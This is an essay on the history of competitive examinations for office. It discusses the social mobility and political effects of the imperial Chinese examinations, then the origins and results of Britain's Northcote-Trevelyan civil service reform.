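In records of about 74,000 *jinshi* from the tenth century to 1903, on average 2.14% of officials' sons finished in the top three of their year, compared with 1.38% of other graduates. This advantage shrank between the Song dynasty and the end of the Ming, while men from densely populated areas, which were usually more developed, did increasingly well. Over the whole period, an increase of one standard deviation in the population density of a man's home area raised his odds of a top-three place by 37%.

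One explanation is that advantage moved from political families to rich regions. Chen and colleagues found that commoners gained from the Song reforms, which fits a decline in the advantage of political families. Peng (2025) found in *Meritocracy Reimagined* that access to office remained uneven across regions under the Qing.

But rich and poor families lived in the same places, so population density doesn't show how wealthy a candidate's family was. These figures treat a poor scholar from a crowded prefecture as more advantaged than a landlord's son from a sparsely populated one. Regional quotas also limited how many men from the developed provinces could pass, so those who did had beaten stronger competition and were more likely to rank near the top. Part of the growing advantage of rich regions may therefore be a side effect of rules meant to help poor ones. Some shift from political to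 economic advantage seems likely, but nobody can say how large it was without better records of what candidates' families owned.

Evidence from the Ming suggests that wealth could even count against a man in the palace examination, the last round. In *Intergenerational mobility through inhabited meritocracy*, Zhang and Zheng (2023) studied 12,427 men who passed across 46 examinations between 1400 and 1580. They argue that success in the metropolitan examination, where the papers were anonymous, depended largely on merit. Nobody failed the palace examination that followed, and its examiners knew whose papers they were reading. Men with relatives in the bureaucracy did better in this round, and men from affluent families did worse.

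Zhang and Zheng think the emperor was choosing men who suited his political needs. *Favoritism in Meritocracy* found favouritism towards grand secretaries' home regions at the same stage, which also suggests that connections helped when examiners knew the candidates' names. But every man in Zhang and Zheng's data had already passed the metropolitan examination, so wealth may have helped candidates greatly in the years of study beforehand, even if it counted against them at the palace examination.

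### Examiners as patrons

Family could also affect graduates' careers after the examinations. Huang followed the Jiangnan graduates for about twenty years after they passed the provincial examination. Allowing for their age on passing and their provincial ranking, a father's status seemed to make little difference to success in the national examination, but the highest status reached by any of the three direct ancestors did matter. Once in government, men whose fathers had held higher offices reached higher offices themselves, especially above the entry level. Huang suspects that nepotism and the purchase of posts were responsible.

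Huang's result shows that a degree did not always cancel out family background. In the Tang sample, by contrast, a father's rank hardly mattered for graduates. The two results may not contradict each other, because the samples are a thousand years apart and Huang's men had only a provincial degree when he began to follow them.

Graduates also gained patrons through the examinations, because candidates customarily regarded their examiners as teachers. Ying Bai and Ruixue Jia found in *Meritocracy and the Networks It Forged* that a tie to a powerful examiner helped most when a man's results were also good.

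Suppose, using invented numbers, that 2% of graduates with ordinary results and no powerful examiner reach high office, compared with 4% of those with only a strong result and 3% of those with only a powerful examiner. If the two effects added up, a man with both would have a 5% chance. If each made the other more valuable, as Bai and Jia found, he might have a 12% chance. People who look at the men in high office will see many excellent results and conclude that merit put them there. They are less likely to think of the men with equally good results whose examiners had no influence.

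Bai and Jia think this helps explain why people accepted the system as legitimate even though networks mattered greatly. Ties to examiners still mattered after the political upheavals of the 1840s, although different examiners became influential.

These ties differed from the family connections Hymes had in mind because a man could acquire one by passing under a particular examiner. A newcomer could therefore benefit as well as a minister's son. A powerful examiner may also have been a good judge of ability, as some admirals were in the Royal Navy, so the tie was not necessarily pure favouritism. Even so, two men with the same results could have very different careers because of who had examined them, and a successful newcomer might owe much of his rise to a senior official.

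### Who is missing from the records

Women could not sit the examinations, and they appear in these sources mainly as mothers, wives and daughters. Men who failed are almost as hard to find, because the lists and directories name successful candidates. Historians use scattered remarks in local histories and imperial edicts to estimate how many others tried. Systematic records are rare even for men who passed the prefectural examinations. Lists of *jinshi* also leave out the many officials who bought their posts or entered office another way.

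The poor are the least likely to appear in these records. The Tang epitaphs cover men whose families could afford an inscribed stone, although more than 30% of these men had no office or rank. Genealogies include men much further down the social scale, but a clan needed at least one literate member to compile one. Shiue chose the seven clans to resemble the wider population, yet around 1790 they made up only about 2% of one county's population. Studies of fathers and sons also miss men who had no sons, and poorer men had fewer sons on average. A landless labourer who never married would probably not appear in any of these studies.

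## Did the examinations limit the emperor or strengthen him?

As ministers' families lost their hold on high office, most of that power seems to have gone to the emperor. Filling posts by rule could have limited him by making it harder to appoint favourites, but he made the final decision on how graduates were ranked and could promote, dismiss or execute them afterwards.

Jia, Roland and Xie point out in *A Theory of Power Structure and Institutional Compatibility* that imperial China gave commoners more chances to join the elite than premodern Europe did, although its rule of law and property rights were weaker. One explanation is that wider access to office helped to concentrate power in the emperor's hands.

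### Why replaceable officials obey

The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three colleagues developed the general argument, known as selectorate theory. Every ruler needs some supporters to stay in power and chooses them from a larger pool, the selectorate. In China the supporters were roughly the top officials, and the selectorate was everyone eligible to become one.

Suppose a minister is thinking of backing a rival for the throne. If the rival wins, he can choose his ministers from everyone eligible. If he fills *W* posts at random from *S* eligible men, the minister's chance of getting one is *W*/*S*. In an invented example with 100 posts and only 200 eligible men, all from great families, his chance is one in two. If an examination raises the pool to 10,000, it falls to one in a hundred. The emperor has to treat the minister well to keep him loyal when the pool is small,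 but can offer much less and demand much more when it is large, because the minister then has so little to gain from a change of ruler. The examination strengthens the emperor in this way without changing his legal powers.

Real usurpers reward fellow plotters first rather than choosing at random, and an experienced minister is hard to replace. The pool of serious candidates was also much smaller than the number of men who could sit the examinations. The Ming produced about 89 *jinshi* a year, so if each lived another 25 years, there were only about 2,200 of them at a time, though this was still far more than the number of top posts.

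An official's ability to resist the emperor also depends on what he would have left if he lost his post. *Noble No More*, by Chen, Fan and Huang, describes how the great clans had their own land, followers and prestige before the examinations. Under the Eastern Jin dynasty (317–420), people spoke of the "co-rule" of the Wang clan and the imperial Sima family, and one clan member, Wang Meng, refused the emperor's requests several times without punishment. Under the Ming, by contrast, an examination graduate named Zhang Mao was demoted merely for suggesting that the court cancel the Lantern Festival. Most of what Zhang had came from his degree and his office. These two anecdotes, a thousand years apart, illustrate the difference but prove little.

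Emperors sometimes relied on this dependence. In 755 the frontier general An Lushan began a rebellion that the Tang dynasty barely survived, and the court then had to share power with generals across the country. Emperors of the ninth century often put civilian officials in charge of the provinces and their armies because they thought civilians were more loyal than generals. A family that had spent years preparing a son for the examinations had reason to want the dynasty to last.

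Peng argues that the examinations also shaped what officials believed. Boys spent their youth memorizing texts about hierarchy and loyalty to superiors, much as clergy in medieval Europe shared a training in scripture and Latin. An emperor could not watch every official, so he had reason to want officials who would obey unwatched. But this kind of loyalty is hard to tell from caution, and Zhang Mao criticized the court despite his training.

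The selectorate argument is weak in treating officials as isolated individuals, since graduates felt loyal to their classmates and examiners. The examinations weakened family alliances among officials but encouraged these new ones, which were probably less dangerous to the throne because they came with no land or soldiers.

### Keeping rich families from the top

Huang and Yang (2022) argue in *A Longevity Mechanism of Chinese Absolutism* that emperors had most to fear from people whose strength came from something the throne did not control, such as land, wealth or inherited position. An examination could protect the emperor by letting new men in and keeping these people out of the highest posts.

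To test this, Huang and Yang used records of 12,752 candidates from the Ming dynasty. They estimated a candidate's wealth from his number of wives and his political connections from his father's post. At the first two levels of the examinations, where marking was anonymous, neither had a statistically significant effect on results. At the highest level, wealthier men did worse, as Zhang and Zheng also found in the palace examination. Huang and Yang suggest that the state may have deliberately discriminated against them.

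The result at the highest level fits the theory better than a simple explanation based on fairness, since an emperor who only wanted the best essays would have had no reason to mark rich men down. But the number of wives is a rough measure of wealth, because older men had had more time to marry again. The results also leave out boys whose families could not afford the schooling. This hardly matters for the selectorate argument, because an emperor threatened by great landowners gains from a supply of moderately prosperous scholars even if none of them is a farmer's son.

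### Examinations and parliaments

European kings faced a similar danger from their nobles, and many of them ended up with parliaments. A comparison of 4,119 rulers in 112 states across Eurasia, from the first century to the eighteenth, suggests that examinations and parliaments were associated with similar gains in stability. Rulers who held at least one examination during their reign stayed in power 4.8 years longer than otherwise similar rulers who held none. For parliaments, the difference was 4.9 years. Examinations were also associated with a larger drop in the risk of being overthrown than parliaments were. The states with examinations included Korea (958 to 1894) and Vietnam (1075 to 1913).

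The numbers are similar even though the political arrangements were opposite. A parliament let nobles and towns meet, bargain with the king as a group and refuse him money. They had less reason to rebel because they could hold him to his promises. The examinations let ambitious men enter the emperor's service one at a time, and gave them no assembly where they could refuse him anything. They also had less reason to rebel, but in their case it was because each had little chance of doing better under someone else.

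It is doubtful, though, that examinations added 4.8 years to a reign. One reason is that a longer reign is more likely to include an examination. If a state holds an examination every third year, a ruler who lasts one year has only a one in three chance of holding one, while a ruler who lasts three years is certain to. The group without examinations will therefore contain more short reigns, even if examinations have no effect on how long rulers last. The same bias applies to parliaments. Although the comparison covers 4,119 rulers, it also contains far fewer independent cases, because only a few neighbouring states adopted examinations, and they copied them from China.

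Peaceful states also find it easier to organize examinations. *A Quantitative History of Regicide in China* (Chen and Lin, 2026) studied 1,948 rulers of states in what is now China and found that 35.7% died unnaturally. Wars, droughts, floods and a larger number of competing states all raised the risk. Rulers who had named a successor were safer, while those who came to the throne under a regency of ministers were in more danger. Chinese emperors had an advantage in naming a successor. According to *The Rise of the Stationary Bandit*, more than 80% of them had at least one son, and they could pass over the eldest for an abler one.

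But Chen and Lin's work also supports part of the selectorate argument. Peasant uprisings caused only 1.4% of the killings. Rulers' relatives, trusted ministers and invading armies caused the rest, so an institution that kept ministers obedient addressed a real threat.

The record of individual dynasties is mixed. *Ruler Survival in China, Europe, and the Islamic World*, an unsigned online comparison of recent datasets, gives these figures for the rulers in one of them:

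| Period | Average reign (years) | Share deposed |
|---|---|---|
| Western Han (202 BCE–9 CE) | 17.1 | 7% |
| Age of division (220–581) | 10.3 | 40% |
| Tang (618–907) | 13.8 | 30% |
| Ming (1368–1644) | 18.2 | 0% |

The examinations seem to have helped keep strong emperors strong, though the evidence does not support putting a precise number of years on the effect. Emperors were much more secure under the Ming than in the age of division, but a single government over the whole country may have protected them at least as much as the examinations did. Western Han emperors had been nearly as secure as Ming ones, eight centuries before candidates could put themselves forward, and Tang emperors were often overthrown while the examinations were growing in importance.

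### Were officials less safe?

If the examinations made officials easier to replace, we would expect emperors to have become more willing to get rid of them. Chen and colleagues looked for this in the careers of 5,353 officials from 265 to 1644 who have biographies in the official dynastic histories.

In the model, an official's "power base" is the bargaining strength he has apart from his post. The ruler decides how many officials to purge, and the officials decide how hard to resist. Resistance harms both sides, but it harms the ruler more when officials are strong. The ruler does best by leaving officials alone if their strength is above a certain level and purging as many as he can if it is below. A modest loss of strength could therefore suddenly expose officials to a purge.

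The share of officials in the data who were purged, meaning demoted or dismissed at any point in their careers, rose from 16% before the examinations to 42% afterwards. Among grand chancellors, the highest civil officials, the share dismissed rose from 19.7% to 45.4%.

Many other things changed over fourteen centuries, so Chen and colleagues compared local administrators with officials in specialized central departments. They argue that the local administrators were more often commoners recruited by examination; the central officials more often had good connections. Both groups faced similar risks of being purged before 605, the year Chen and colleagues take as the start of the examinations. Afterwards the risk rose by about 15 percentage points more for local administrators than for central officials. The gap remained among purges in which the emperor was directly involved, and emperors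 also executed more of the local administrators.

Critics have raised four objections. The history that Chen and colleagues cite for the date of 605 gives 587. Until 622, only men whom officials had nominated could compete, so the earliest examinations probably helped the aristocracy. The sources do not justify treating local administrators as commoners and central officials as aristocrats. So much else happened in the decade after 605, which ended with civil war and a new dynasty, that nobody can isolate the effect of the examinations.

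Chen and colleagues repeated the analysis without the Tang dynasty and still found the gap. With those three centuries left out, it makes little difference whether the examinations began in 587, 605 or 622, so the wrong date is a minor problem. But leaving out the Tang strengthens the last objection, because the comparison then goes straight from the age of division to the tenth century, and printing, a larger economy and the disappearance of the old aristocracy all came in between.

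The objection about the two groups is the most serious, since the whole design depends on them. Chen and colleagues also classified each man by his last post, and emperors often punished central officials by sending them to the provinces, so some men may count as local administrators because of the purge. Classifying men by where they had spent most of their careers gave similar results, which reduces this concern, but a man demoted early could still end up in the wrong group.

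Dismissals probably did rise, as the selectorate argument predicts, but it is much less certain that the examinations caused the rise. Nicolas Tackett argues that rebels wiped out much of the Tang aristocracy at the end of the ninth century. That would explain the rise equally well, because later officials would have been weaker however the emperor chose them.

### The hope of rising

Most people who prepared for the examinations never held office, but the examinations may still have kept them loyal. Even the lowest degree exempted its holders from taxes and corporal punishment, and they could earn a living by teaching, managing local affairs or assisting officials. A family that failed in one generation could save money and try again in the next, but it would lose that chance if it joined a rebellion. Emperors tried to keep the examinations credible. In 1781 the Qianlong emperor had 56 officials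 in Gansu province executed for selling degrees.

Candidates' hope could also turn into resentment when they failed. Huang Chao, whose rebellion captured the Tang capital in 880, had failed the examinations. So had Hong Xiuquan, who led the Taiping Rebellion of 1850–1864, one of the deadliest wars in history. In present-day Indonesia, people who fail the civil service examination come to see the process as less legitimate and identify less with their country.

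The abolition of the examinations in September 1905 is the best evidence of which effect was stronger. Reformers blamed the examinations for China's weakness, and Japan's victory over Russia that year strengthened their case. In the edict abolishing them, the court complained that while the examinations lasted, students would keep hoping to get a degree by luck and few people would found modern schools. Six years later, a revolution overthrew the Qing dynasty and ended two thousand years of imperial rule.

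Bai and Jia (2016), in *Elite Recruitment and Political Stability*, asked whether abolishing the examinations had contributed to the revolution. They used the government's quotas for how many men in each of 262 prefectures could pass the entry-level examination. These quotas had changed only once under the Qing and took no account of population growth, so men in some prefectures had a much better chance of passing than men in others. If losing that chance led to revolution, the prefectures with the highest quotas per head should have reacted most strongly to the abolition.

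In the 2015 draft of their article, Bai and Jia traced the home prefectures of 1,277 members of the main revolutionary organizations between 1900 and 1906. After the examinations were abolished in September 1905, a prefecture with about twice another's quota per head was 7.7 percentage points more likely to produce revolutionaries, an increase equal to about 48% of the average probability. It was also about 5 points more likely to have an early uprising in 1911, a third of the average. Prefectures with high quotas had not been growing more rebellious before the abolition.

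Bai and Jia considered whether these prefectures were simply more rebellious by nature. Their quotas had no effect on the Boxer Rebellion of 1899–1901, a violent movement against foreigners and Christianity, which suggests they were not. Bai and Jia also used small rivers as a source of differences in quotas that had nothing to do with politics. Prefectures with more small rivers tended to contain more counties, and each county brought its own quota. The results held when they used only the differences in quotas that the rivers could explain.

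Bai and Jia also considered other explanations for the pattern. The abolition might have signalled that the state was weakening, or existing degree holders might have resisted it. Students who went to Japan did help to spread revolution, but they had done so before 1905 too. Bai and Jia concluded that the anger of men who had still hoped to pass fitted the evidence best.

Some people may have rebelled because local elites had begun to treat them worse, whether or not they had ever hoped for a degree themselves. *The Making of Bad Gentry* (Hao, Liu and colleagues, 2022) studies the elites who collected surtaxes to pay for public works. Until the examinations were abolished in 1905, a corrupt member of this group risked losing his right to compete for a higher degree. Afterwards he had less to lose, and protests against local elites increased most in prefectures where the chances of advancement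 had been best.

Either way, the examinations had given people with some education a reason to behave as the government wished. But the evidence comes from the end of the examinations, when families lost a chance they had counted on for centuries, and people may resent losing a chance far more than they value having it. The Tang emperors may therefore have gained less loyalty by opening the examinations than the Qing lost by ending them.

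### A plan or an improvisation?

Many writers assume that an emperor designed the examinations to strengthen his position, because they eventually had that effect. Chen and colleagues take this view, and they repeat a famous story about Taizong, the second Tang emperor. He supposedly exclaimed, "All the talents are within my reach now," when he saw a group of new graduates enter the government offices. The story comes from a collection of anecdotes compiled about three centuries later.

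A rival view is that the examinations were improvised to fill a staff shortage whose causes predated the civil war that brought Gaozu to power. Prefects had once appointed their own assistants from local families, but by the early seventh century the central government chose nearly all of them, so it needed many more recruits. It also knew less about them than before, because great families had been moving to the capitals and had lost touch with their home districts. In 624, two years after his edict on the examinations, Gaozu brought back the aristocratic rectifiers, which would have been strange if he was trying to break the aristocracy. The experiment soon failed because the aristocrats no longer lived in the places they were supposed to judge.

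The great families had little reason to feel threatened by the examinations. Candidates from the capitals, where many aristocrats now lived, had advantages. Six chief ministers under the first two Tang emperors had entered government by examination, and five of them came from prestigious families.

In the 1940s the historian Chen Yinke proposed that the real attack came later, under Empress Wu, who needed allies against a hostile aristocracy. More examination graduates did become chief ministers in her time, but contemporaries would have found it hard to tell that the examinations were responsible. Di Renjie, one of the most admired of these ministers, had reportedly cleared 17,000 overdue legal cases in a year and defied an emperor to save an innocent man. Few people would have attributed his promotion to an examination he had passed decades earlier. The change was so gradual that the families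 it harmed may not have noticed until it was too late to resist.

The explanation that the examinations were improvised is more convincing for 622. The political motive becomes plausible from the late eighth century, when emperors began to punish examiners for passing too many high officials' sons. By then emperors could see how the examinations affected powerful families, which gave them good reason to keep the system. The English Parliament developed in the opposite direction. Kings first used it largely as a court of law, which helped them extend their authority over the nobles, and only later did it seriously limit royal power.

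## What did the Northcote-Trevelyan reformers want?

By the nineteenth century, Parliament had taken so much power from the crown that ministers and party managers, rather than the monarch, gave out most government jobs in Britain. The reformers of the 1850s wanted to end this patronage. They also expected university-educated gentlemen to win the best posts in a fair contest, though historians disagree about how much that expectation explains the reform.

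### How a man got a clerkship

A young man who wanted a clerkship in a government office needed someone to nominate him. Ministers filled some posts in their own departments. The Patronage Secretary to the Treasury, who also managed the government's votes in the House of Commons, filled many others.

Henry Fawcett, a Liberal MP, described the patronage system in a parliamentary debate in February 1870, recorded in Hansard. By then nominees had to pass an examination, but the bargaining was much older. An influential constituent would write to his MP asking for a post for a son or nephew. The MP could recommend someone he knew nothing about or offend a man whose support he needed at the next election. The Patronage Secretary knew even less about the candidate. Small constituencies got the most posts, because a single appointment had more effect there than in Liverpool or Manchester. Fawcett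 thought this made laws against bribery useless, because a struggling tradesman who saw a rich neighbour's son rewarded with a post would naturally expect something for his own vote.

The work was often dull. In his thesis *Sir Charles Edward Trevelyan, Assistant Secretary to the Treasury, 1840-1859*, Armstrong (1975) describes offices where able men spent years copying letters while they waited for their seniors to retire. The chief clerk of the Home Office had taken 53 years to reach his position. Some people tried to buy their way in. On 12 January 1854 *The Times* published an article in favour of reform, and in the same issue an advertiser offered a third of his first three years' salary to anyone who could get him a government post.

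Charles Trevelyan owed his own career to patronage. His guardian helped him get a nomination to the East India Company's service when he was sixteen. He later married the sister of the historian and politician Thomas Babington Macaulay, and this connection helped bring him from India to the Treasury in 1840.

### The report of 1854

The reform began as an attempt to save money. In February 1848 the government faced a revolt over a proposed rise in income tax and set up a committee of MPs to look for savings. Trevelyan told the committee that the Treasury should hire separate clerks for routine copying and choose its higher officials from the best university graduates. The committee rejected the idea, but he later took part in fifteen inquiries into government departments. Stafford Northcote, who had been William Gladstone's private secretary, joined him for nine of them. In April 1853, when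 Gladstone was Chancellor of the Exchequer, the Treasury asked the two men to consider the civil service as a whole.

Northcote and Trevelyan dated their report November 1853, and the government published it the following February. They wrote that the service attracted "the unambitious, and the indolent or incapable", and that families used it for sons who would fail in the open professions. A clerk could count on slow promotion and a pension if he turned up regularly and avoided serious misconduct. They admitted that the service had better people than such a system deserved, and they gave no examples to support their criticism.

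They made four main proposals:

- A central board under a Privy Councillor, a senior adviser to the crown, would examine candidates and check their age, health and character.
- Open competition would replace nomination. Candidates for the higher posts would be between 19 and 25, so that graduates could compete, and candidates for the lower ones between 17 and 21.
- Heads of departments would promote clerks on merit, using a written record of each man's work. Even a routine pay rise would require a satisfactory report.
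- Departments would separate "intellectual" work from "mechanical" work such as copying, and recruit different people for each.

The last proposal mattered greatly for social mobility, because a boy who left school early to earn a living could win a place by examination and still have little chance of reaching the top. Northcote and Trevelyan had already recommended such a division at the Board of Trade, where copyists would earn between £80 and £180 a year and have no claim to promotion to senior posts.

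Gladstone made the report more radical than Northcote and Trevelyan had intended. In their first version, the prime minister would have chosen among the successful candidates, taking account of recommendations from ministers and MPs. Gladstone told them to remove this, because patronage would "wriggle itself once more into possession" of everything it had lost. He also insisted on open competition for the Customs and Inland Revenue, which employed thousands of people in modest local jobs. Northcote and Trevelyan had meant to keep patronage there and add only a qualifying examination. They changed the text in a hurry, and many readers wondered why a customs officer who boarded ships needed to pass a literary examination.

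### Jowett's examination

Benjamin Jowett, a fellow of Balliol College, Oxford, offered to write an open letter on whether large examinations were practicable. Trevelyan welcomed the offer and arranged for the letter to appear with the published report. Ellis, in *Efficiency and Counter-Revolution*, explains Jowett's scheme for the higher posts. He divided the subjects into four groups and required candidates to pass in at least two:

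1. classical literature
2. mathematics and natural science
3. political economy, law and moral philosophy
4. modern languages and modern history

Ellis argues that this favoured Oxford over Cambridge. Oxford's classics course, "Greats", also covered ancient history, philosophy and Roman law, so its students were prepared for the first and third groups. A Cambridge mathematician was well prepared for only the second, and would probably have needed a private tutor to prepare for another.

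The examination for the Indian Civil Service, which Jowett helped to design later in 1854, allows a rough check. Candidates could take as many papers as they liked, for a maximum of 6,875 marks. Greek and Latin carried about 1,500 marks, moral sciences 500 and mathematics 1,000. An Oxford Greats man could compete for 29% of the marks in his own subjects, a Cambridge classicist for 22%, and a Cambridge mathematician for 14.5%. But a man who was good at both classics and mathematics could compete for 36%, so the scheme did not put every Cambridge man at a disadvantage. The marks show a much clearer bias towards university subjects than towards Oxford.

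Some contemporaries thought the approach absurd. Edwin Chadwick, a public health reformer, accepted open competition but wanted practical tests, and pointed out that no merchant would examine a clerk on Sophocles. The Spectator's *Reorganization of the Civil Service* (1854) joked that Jowett's standards would drive almost all of Britain's statesmen out of public service.

### From the first defeat to open competition

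The coalition cabinet discussed the plan on 26 January 1854, and the Peelites, the free-trade Conservatives who included Gladstone, outvoted the Whigs. The government announced a bill, but Trevelyan had already damaged its chances by giving the press details of a confidential report that some ministers knew little about.

Civil servants were furious. George Arbuthnot, who had worked for the government for 34 years, replied that the faults lay in how the offices were organized, not in the staff. The novelist Anthony Trollope, who worked for the Post Office, later rejected the charge of idleness in *The Civil Service as a Profession* and mocked the "pundits" who wanted to chop up his profession and boil it young again. James Stephen, a former head of the Colonial Office, made a more serious objection. He doubted that the work could satisfy brilliant graduates, and thought the country needed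 steady men of business, "not statesmen in disguise". If clerks spent most of the day on routine work, a harder examination might only produce more frustrated clerks. The reformers could answer that this was why they wanted to separate routine work from intellectual work.

Lower-ranking civil servants had other worries. The *Civil Service Gazette* calculated that the bottom two-thirds of the country's 16,000 civil servants earned an average of £86 a year. It said a competitive examination for such poorly paid jobs was a mockery. Trevelyan answered in a letter signed "Civil Servant" that most posts would suit people with an ordinary commercial or elementary education. But he had spent so long writing about university men that many readers did not believe him.

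Gladstone gave up the bill in May 1854, saying that Parliament had no time for it. Macaulay had seen this coming in March, writing that "the pear is not ripe" after he found everyone at his club angry with Trevelyan.

On 21 May 1855 the government brought in a compromise by Order in Council, which did not require an Act of Parliament. The order created a Civil Service Commission to check the age, health, character and education of people whom ministers had nominated. Departments could hold a competition among several nominees, but nobody could compete without a patron. That July the Commons rejected a motion for open competition by fifteen votes. The Spectator hoped in 1856 that competition among nominees would soon become normal.

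Limited competition was also easy to rig, since a patron could nominate the man he wanted alongside two others who were sure to fail. Trevelyan already knew about the problem. The Treasury had tried such contests when Lord Melbourne was prime minister, and an official there had described how people rigged them. Melbourne's successor, Robert Peel, dropped them and returned to plain patronage.

In February 1870 Gladstone, by then prime minister, answered Fawcett in the Commons. He criticized the rule that every vacancy must have three candidates, because it guaranteed that two of them would fail, however good they were. He compared the rule to an official deciding how much meat should come to London. He also said that open competition needed no new law. On 4 June 1870 another Order in Council made open competition the normal way into most home departments.

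But Gladstone kept an exception for certain senior positions, known as staff appointments, which ministers could still fill from outside the service without competition. He was anxious to make this clear in advance, so that men who had won their places by examination would not think they had a right to the top jobs.

### Corruption, class and revolution

American reformers admired the British changes as a victory over corruption. In his introduction to Dorman Eaton's *Civil Service in Great Britain* (1880), George William Curtis described the changes as a logical step in England's political progress, after 160 years of parties using public offices for their own benefit. The private letters strongly support this view. Trevelyan told Gladstone in November 1853 that governments habitually used patronage to corrupt MPs and voters. Gladstone told Northcote he was "keenly anxious to strike a blow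 at Parliamentary patronage", although his own government benefited from it.

But Gladstone also expected the upper classes to gain. In January 1854 he wrote to Lord John Russell that open competition would "strengthen and multiply the ties" between the higher classes and administrative power, and give those classes "a command over the higher parts of the civil service" that they had never had.

Gladstone stressed this point in his letter partly to reassure Russell, a leading Whig who had just told him he would oppose any change in how the government made appointments. The letter was probably still sincere. Trevelyan made a similar argument to another critic, Captain O'Brien, calling the examinations "decidedly aristocratic" because they would keep out people of lower rank who had got in through patronage. Gladstone also defended the aristocracy in the Commons in 1855.

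Trevelyan told different people different things. A few weeks after his reply to O'Brien, he told the editor of *The Times* that aristocratic families would oppose reform because they used the civil service to support their relatives. Both statements could be true, since a duke might find a place for his incapable son and an MP might find one for a shopkeeper's son. But Trevelyan chose the statement that suited each reader, so no single letter is a reliable guide to what he wanted.

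Robert Lowe, Chancellor of the Exchequer when the government issued the 1870 Order, was more direct. In 1873 he explained to a committee of MPs why higher officials should have a different education from the rest. He meant the education given by the colleges and the public schools, which were the expensive private schools of the English elite. He said it created "a sort of freemasonry among men", which he thought extremely desirable. Lowe was talking about a shared manner and outlook, which an examination in Greek would reward only indirectly. His evidence is better for the aims of 1870 than for those of 1853, since he did not write the original report.

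Two other historians see a fear of revolution behind the reform. The Marxist historian Peter Gowan argued in 1987 that the reformers used the language of merit to silence working-class and radical middle-class critics and hold back democracy. Ellis thinks the reformers wanted not only a better public image but also officials who would loyally defend the state against unrest. In this reading, they chose Greats because Jowett and others had recently redesigned it to produce responsible men after a period of religious rebellion among Oxford students.

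Trevelyan supplied the best evidence for this view. He told an official inquiry in 1875 that the revolutions of 1848 "gave us a shake" and made people willing to put the country's house in order. His letters from 1848 show that he was worried. He asked Macaulay for help in answering the Chartists, who campaigned for votes for working men, and he helped to start a newspaper to spread "correct opinions" among workers. Many civil servants served as special constables against the Chartists that spring. Eaton, an admirer who had corresponded with Trevelyan, also called the reform "an antidote against revolutions", so he saw no conflict between cleaning up government and protecting it from popular revolt.

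The dates weaken the argument a little. On 21 February 1848, the day before the revolution began in Paris, the government proposed its committee on spending because of the budget. Revolution cannot have started the process, although it may well have kept it going. Trevelyan was also speaking 27 years later. A simpler explanation than Ellis's theory about Greats, and one Ellis partly accepts, is that most of the reformers had been to Oxford and naturally favoured what they knew. The officials who dealt with unrest most directly were also travelling inspectors, whereas the examination was mainly for young office clerks.

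There is better evidence that the reformers worried about educated men without connections. The Dean of Carlisle, whom Trevelyan consulted, warned that without open competition such men might become "dangerous and discontented". Bai and Jia's work on the end of the Chinese examinations suggests that this fear was reasonable in principle. But the historian Lenore O'Boyle found that Britain did not have a serious surplus of educated men at the time.

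The reformers probably saw little tension between these aims. They wanted to end corrupt appointments, and were confident that men of their own education would deserve to win. In Rawls's terms, they were arguing for careers open to talents, and did not intend to give a labourer's son the same prospects as a gentleman's. Dean Dawes of Hereford, one of their allies, came closer to offering equal prospects when he arranged for pupils at his village school to compete for one post a year as an exciseman.

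### How much came from China and India?

British politicians knew about the Chinese examinations, which had come up as a model in the House of Lords in 1853. MDWiki's *Northcote–Trevelyan Report* states that the examinations influenced the report, but cites no source. In 1855, *The Economist* dismissed competitive examinations as a foreign idea from Berlin and Peking.

The evidence points more strongly to British sources than to China. Trevelyan's proposals grew out of his frustrations at the Treasury, and he collected examples from the Bank of England and the railways. Jowett wrote that he had drawn on his experience as an examiner at Oxford, which had held competitive examinations since 1800. Age was also an important difference between the Chinese and British systems. A typical *jinshi* passed in his mid-thirties, after repeated attempts, and would have been about ten years too old for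 the British competition. China may have helped make the idea of competitive examinations familiar, and the East India Company, which had long traded there, could have brought knowledge of the Chinese system to London. But there is no good evidence that China's example shaped the plan itself.

India had a more direct influence. Until the 1850s, the directors of the East India Company nominated the young men who would govern its territories. Their nominees then had to study at the Company's college, Haileybury, but by 1824 it had expelled only 20 of its 271 entrants. In 1853 Parliament decided to replace the directors' nominations with open competition, and Macaulay, Jowett and others worked out the details the following year. Trevelyan wrote in January 1854 that the same examiners could choose men for both the Indian and home civil services. Fawcett was still using India's success as an argument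 in 1870.

Yet many politicians did not think the Indian case applied at home. Charles Wood, the minister who introduced the change for India, opposed it for Britain in cabinet. Macaulay told the Commons in 1853 that the home service could manage with some men of limited ability because much of its work was routine, while in India about 800 officials were responsible for 120 million people. Reform was also politically easier in India. The East India Company's directors came from some fifty or sixty connected families in London and nearby counties, so MPs could abolish the directors' patronage without losing any of their own. Trevelyan had also proposed a central examining board for Britain in 1849, before the Indian reform. The Indian example probably made open competition look practical and encouraged the reformers to ask for more than they otherwise would have.

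### Who could sit the Indian examination?

Macaulay also told the Commons that open competition would let Indians into the higher ranks of their own government "by conquest, as a matter of right", and not as a favour. The rules allowed this, but until 1922 candidates could sit the examination only in London. An Indian family had to pay for a long voyage, living costs in England and probably tutors, with no assurance that their son would pass. The first Indian to succeed, Satyendranath Tagore, did so in 1863, eight years after the first examination. Candidates in China had also faced long journeys, but the state held the earlier rounds in their own provinces.

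The age limits made matters worse. Macaulay's committee had proposed admitting candidates up to the age of 25, but the government lowered the limit in stages, to 19 by the late 1870s. An Indian candidate then had to master an English syllabus and reach London at an age when many English boys had only just left school. Even with the same limit for everyone and honest marking, the rule gave English boys a large advantage.

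Lowering the maximum age also hurt English graduates. Over 60% of the successful candidates in the first five years had been to Oxford or Cambridge, and Ellis notes that their share fell in the 1860s as the limit came down. At home, the government raised the minimum age for the higher examination from 18 to 22 in 1895, which shut out most young men who weren't at university because few of them could afford to wait that long to start earning.

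## Did open competition change who ran the British civil service?

Within a few years of 1870, open competition changed how most government clerks got their jobs. The departments closest to ministers changed much less, and a century later most senior officials still came from professional and managerial families.

### Patronage after 1870

In *The dynamics of institutional change*, Brufal (2026) used the annual reports of the Civil Service Commission to study nearly 10,000 people who took clerk-level posts between 1864 and 1875. The reports give each person's department, job title and route of entry. Departments could not easily hide patronage appointments, because a clerk needed the Commission's approval to earn a pension, and the Commission listed everyone it approved.

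Brufal counts limited competition as patronage. Many of these contests involved little competition, since in 1862 only 100 of 858 had the three qualified nominees that the rules required.

The 1870 Order covered most departments but not all, so Brufal could compare the two groups. Before 1870, over 99% of entrants came in through patronage. Afterwards the share fell to roughly 40% in the reformed departments and 80% in the others. Patronage therefore fell by about 40 percentage points more in the reformed departments, which suggests that the Order caused a drop of about that size. Brufal's own estimates, which allow for differences between departments and years, are 34 to 40 points.

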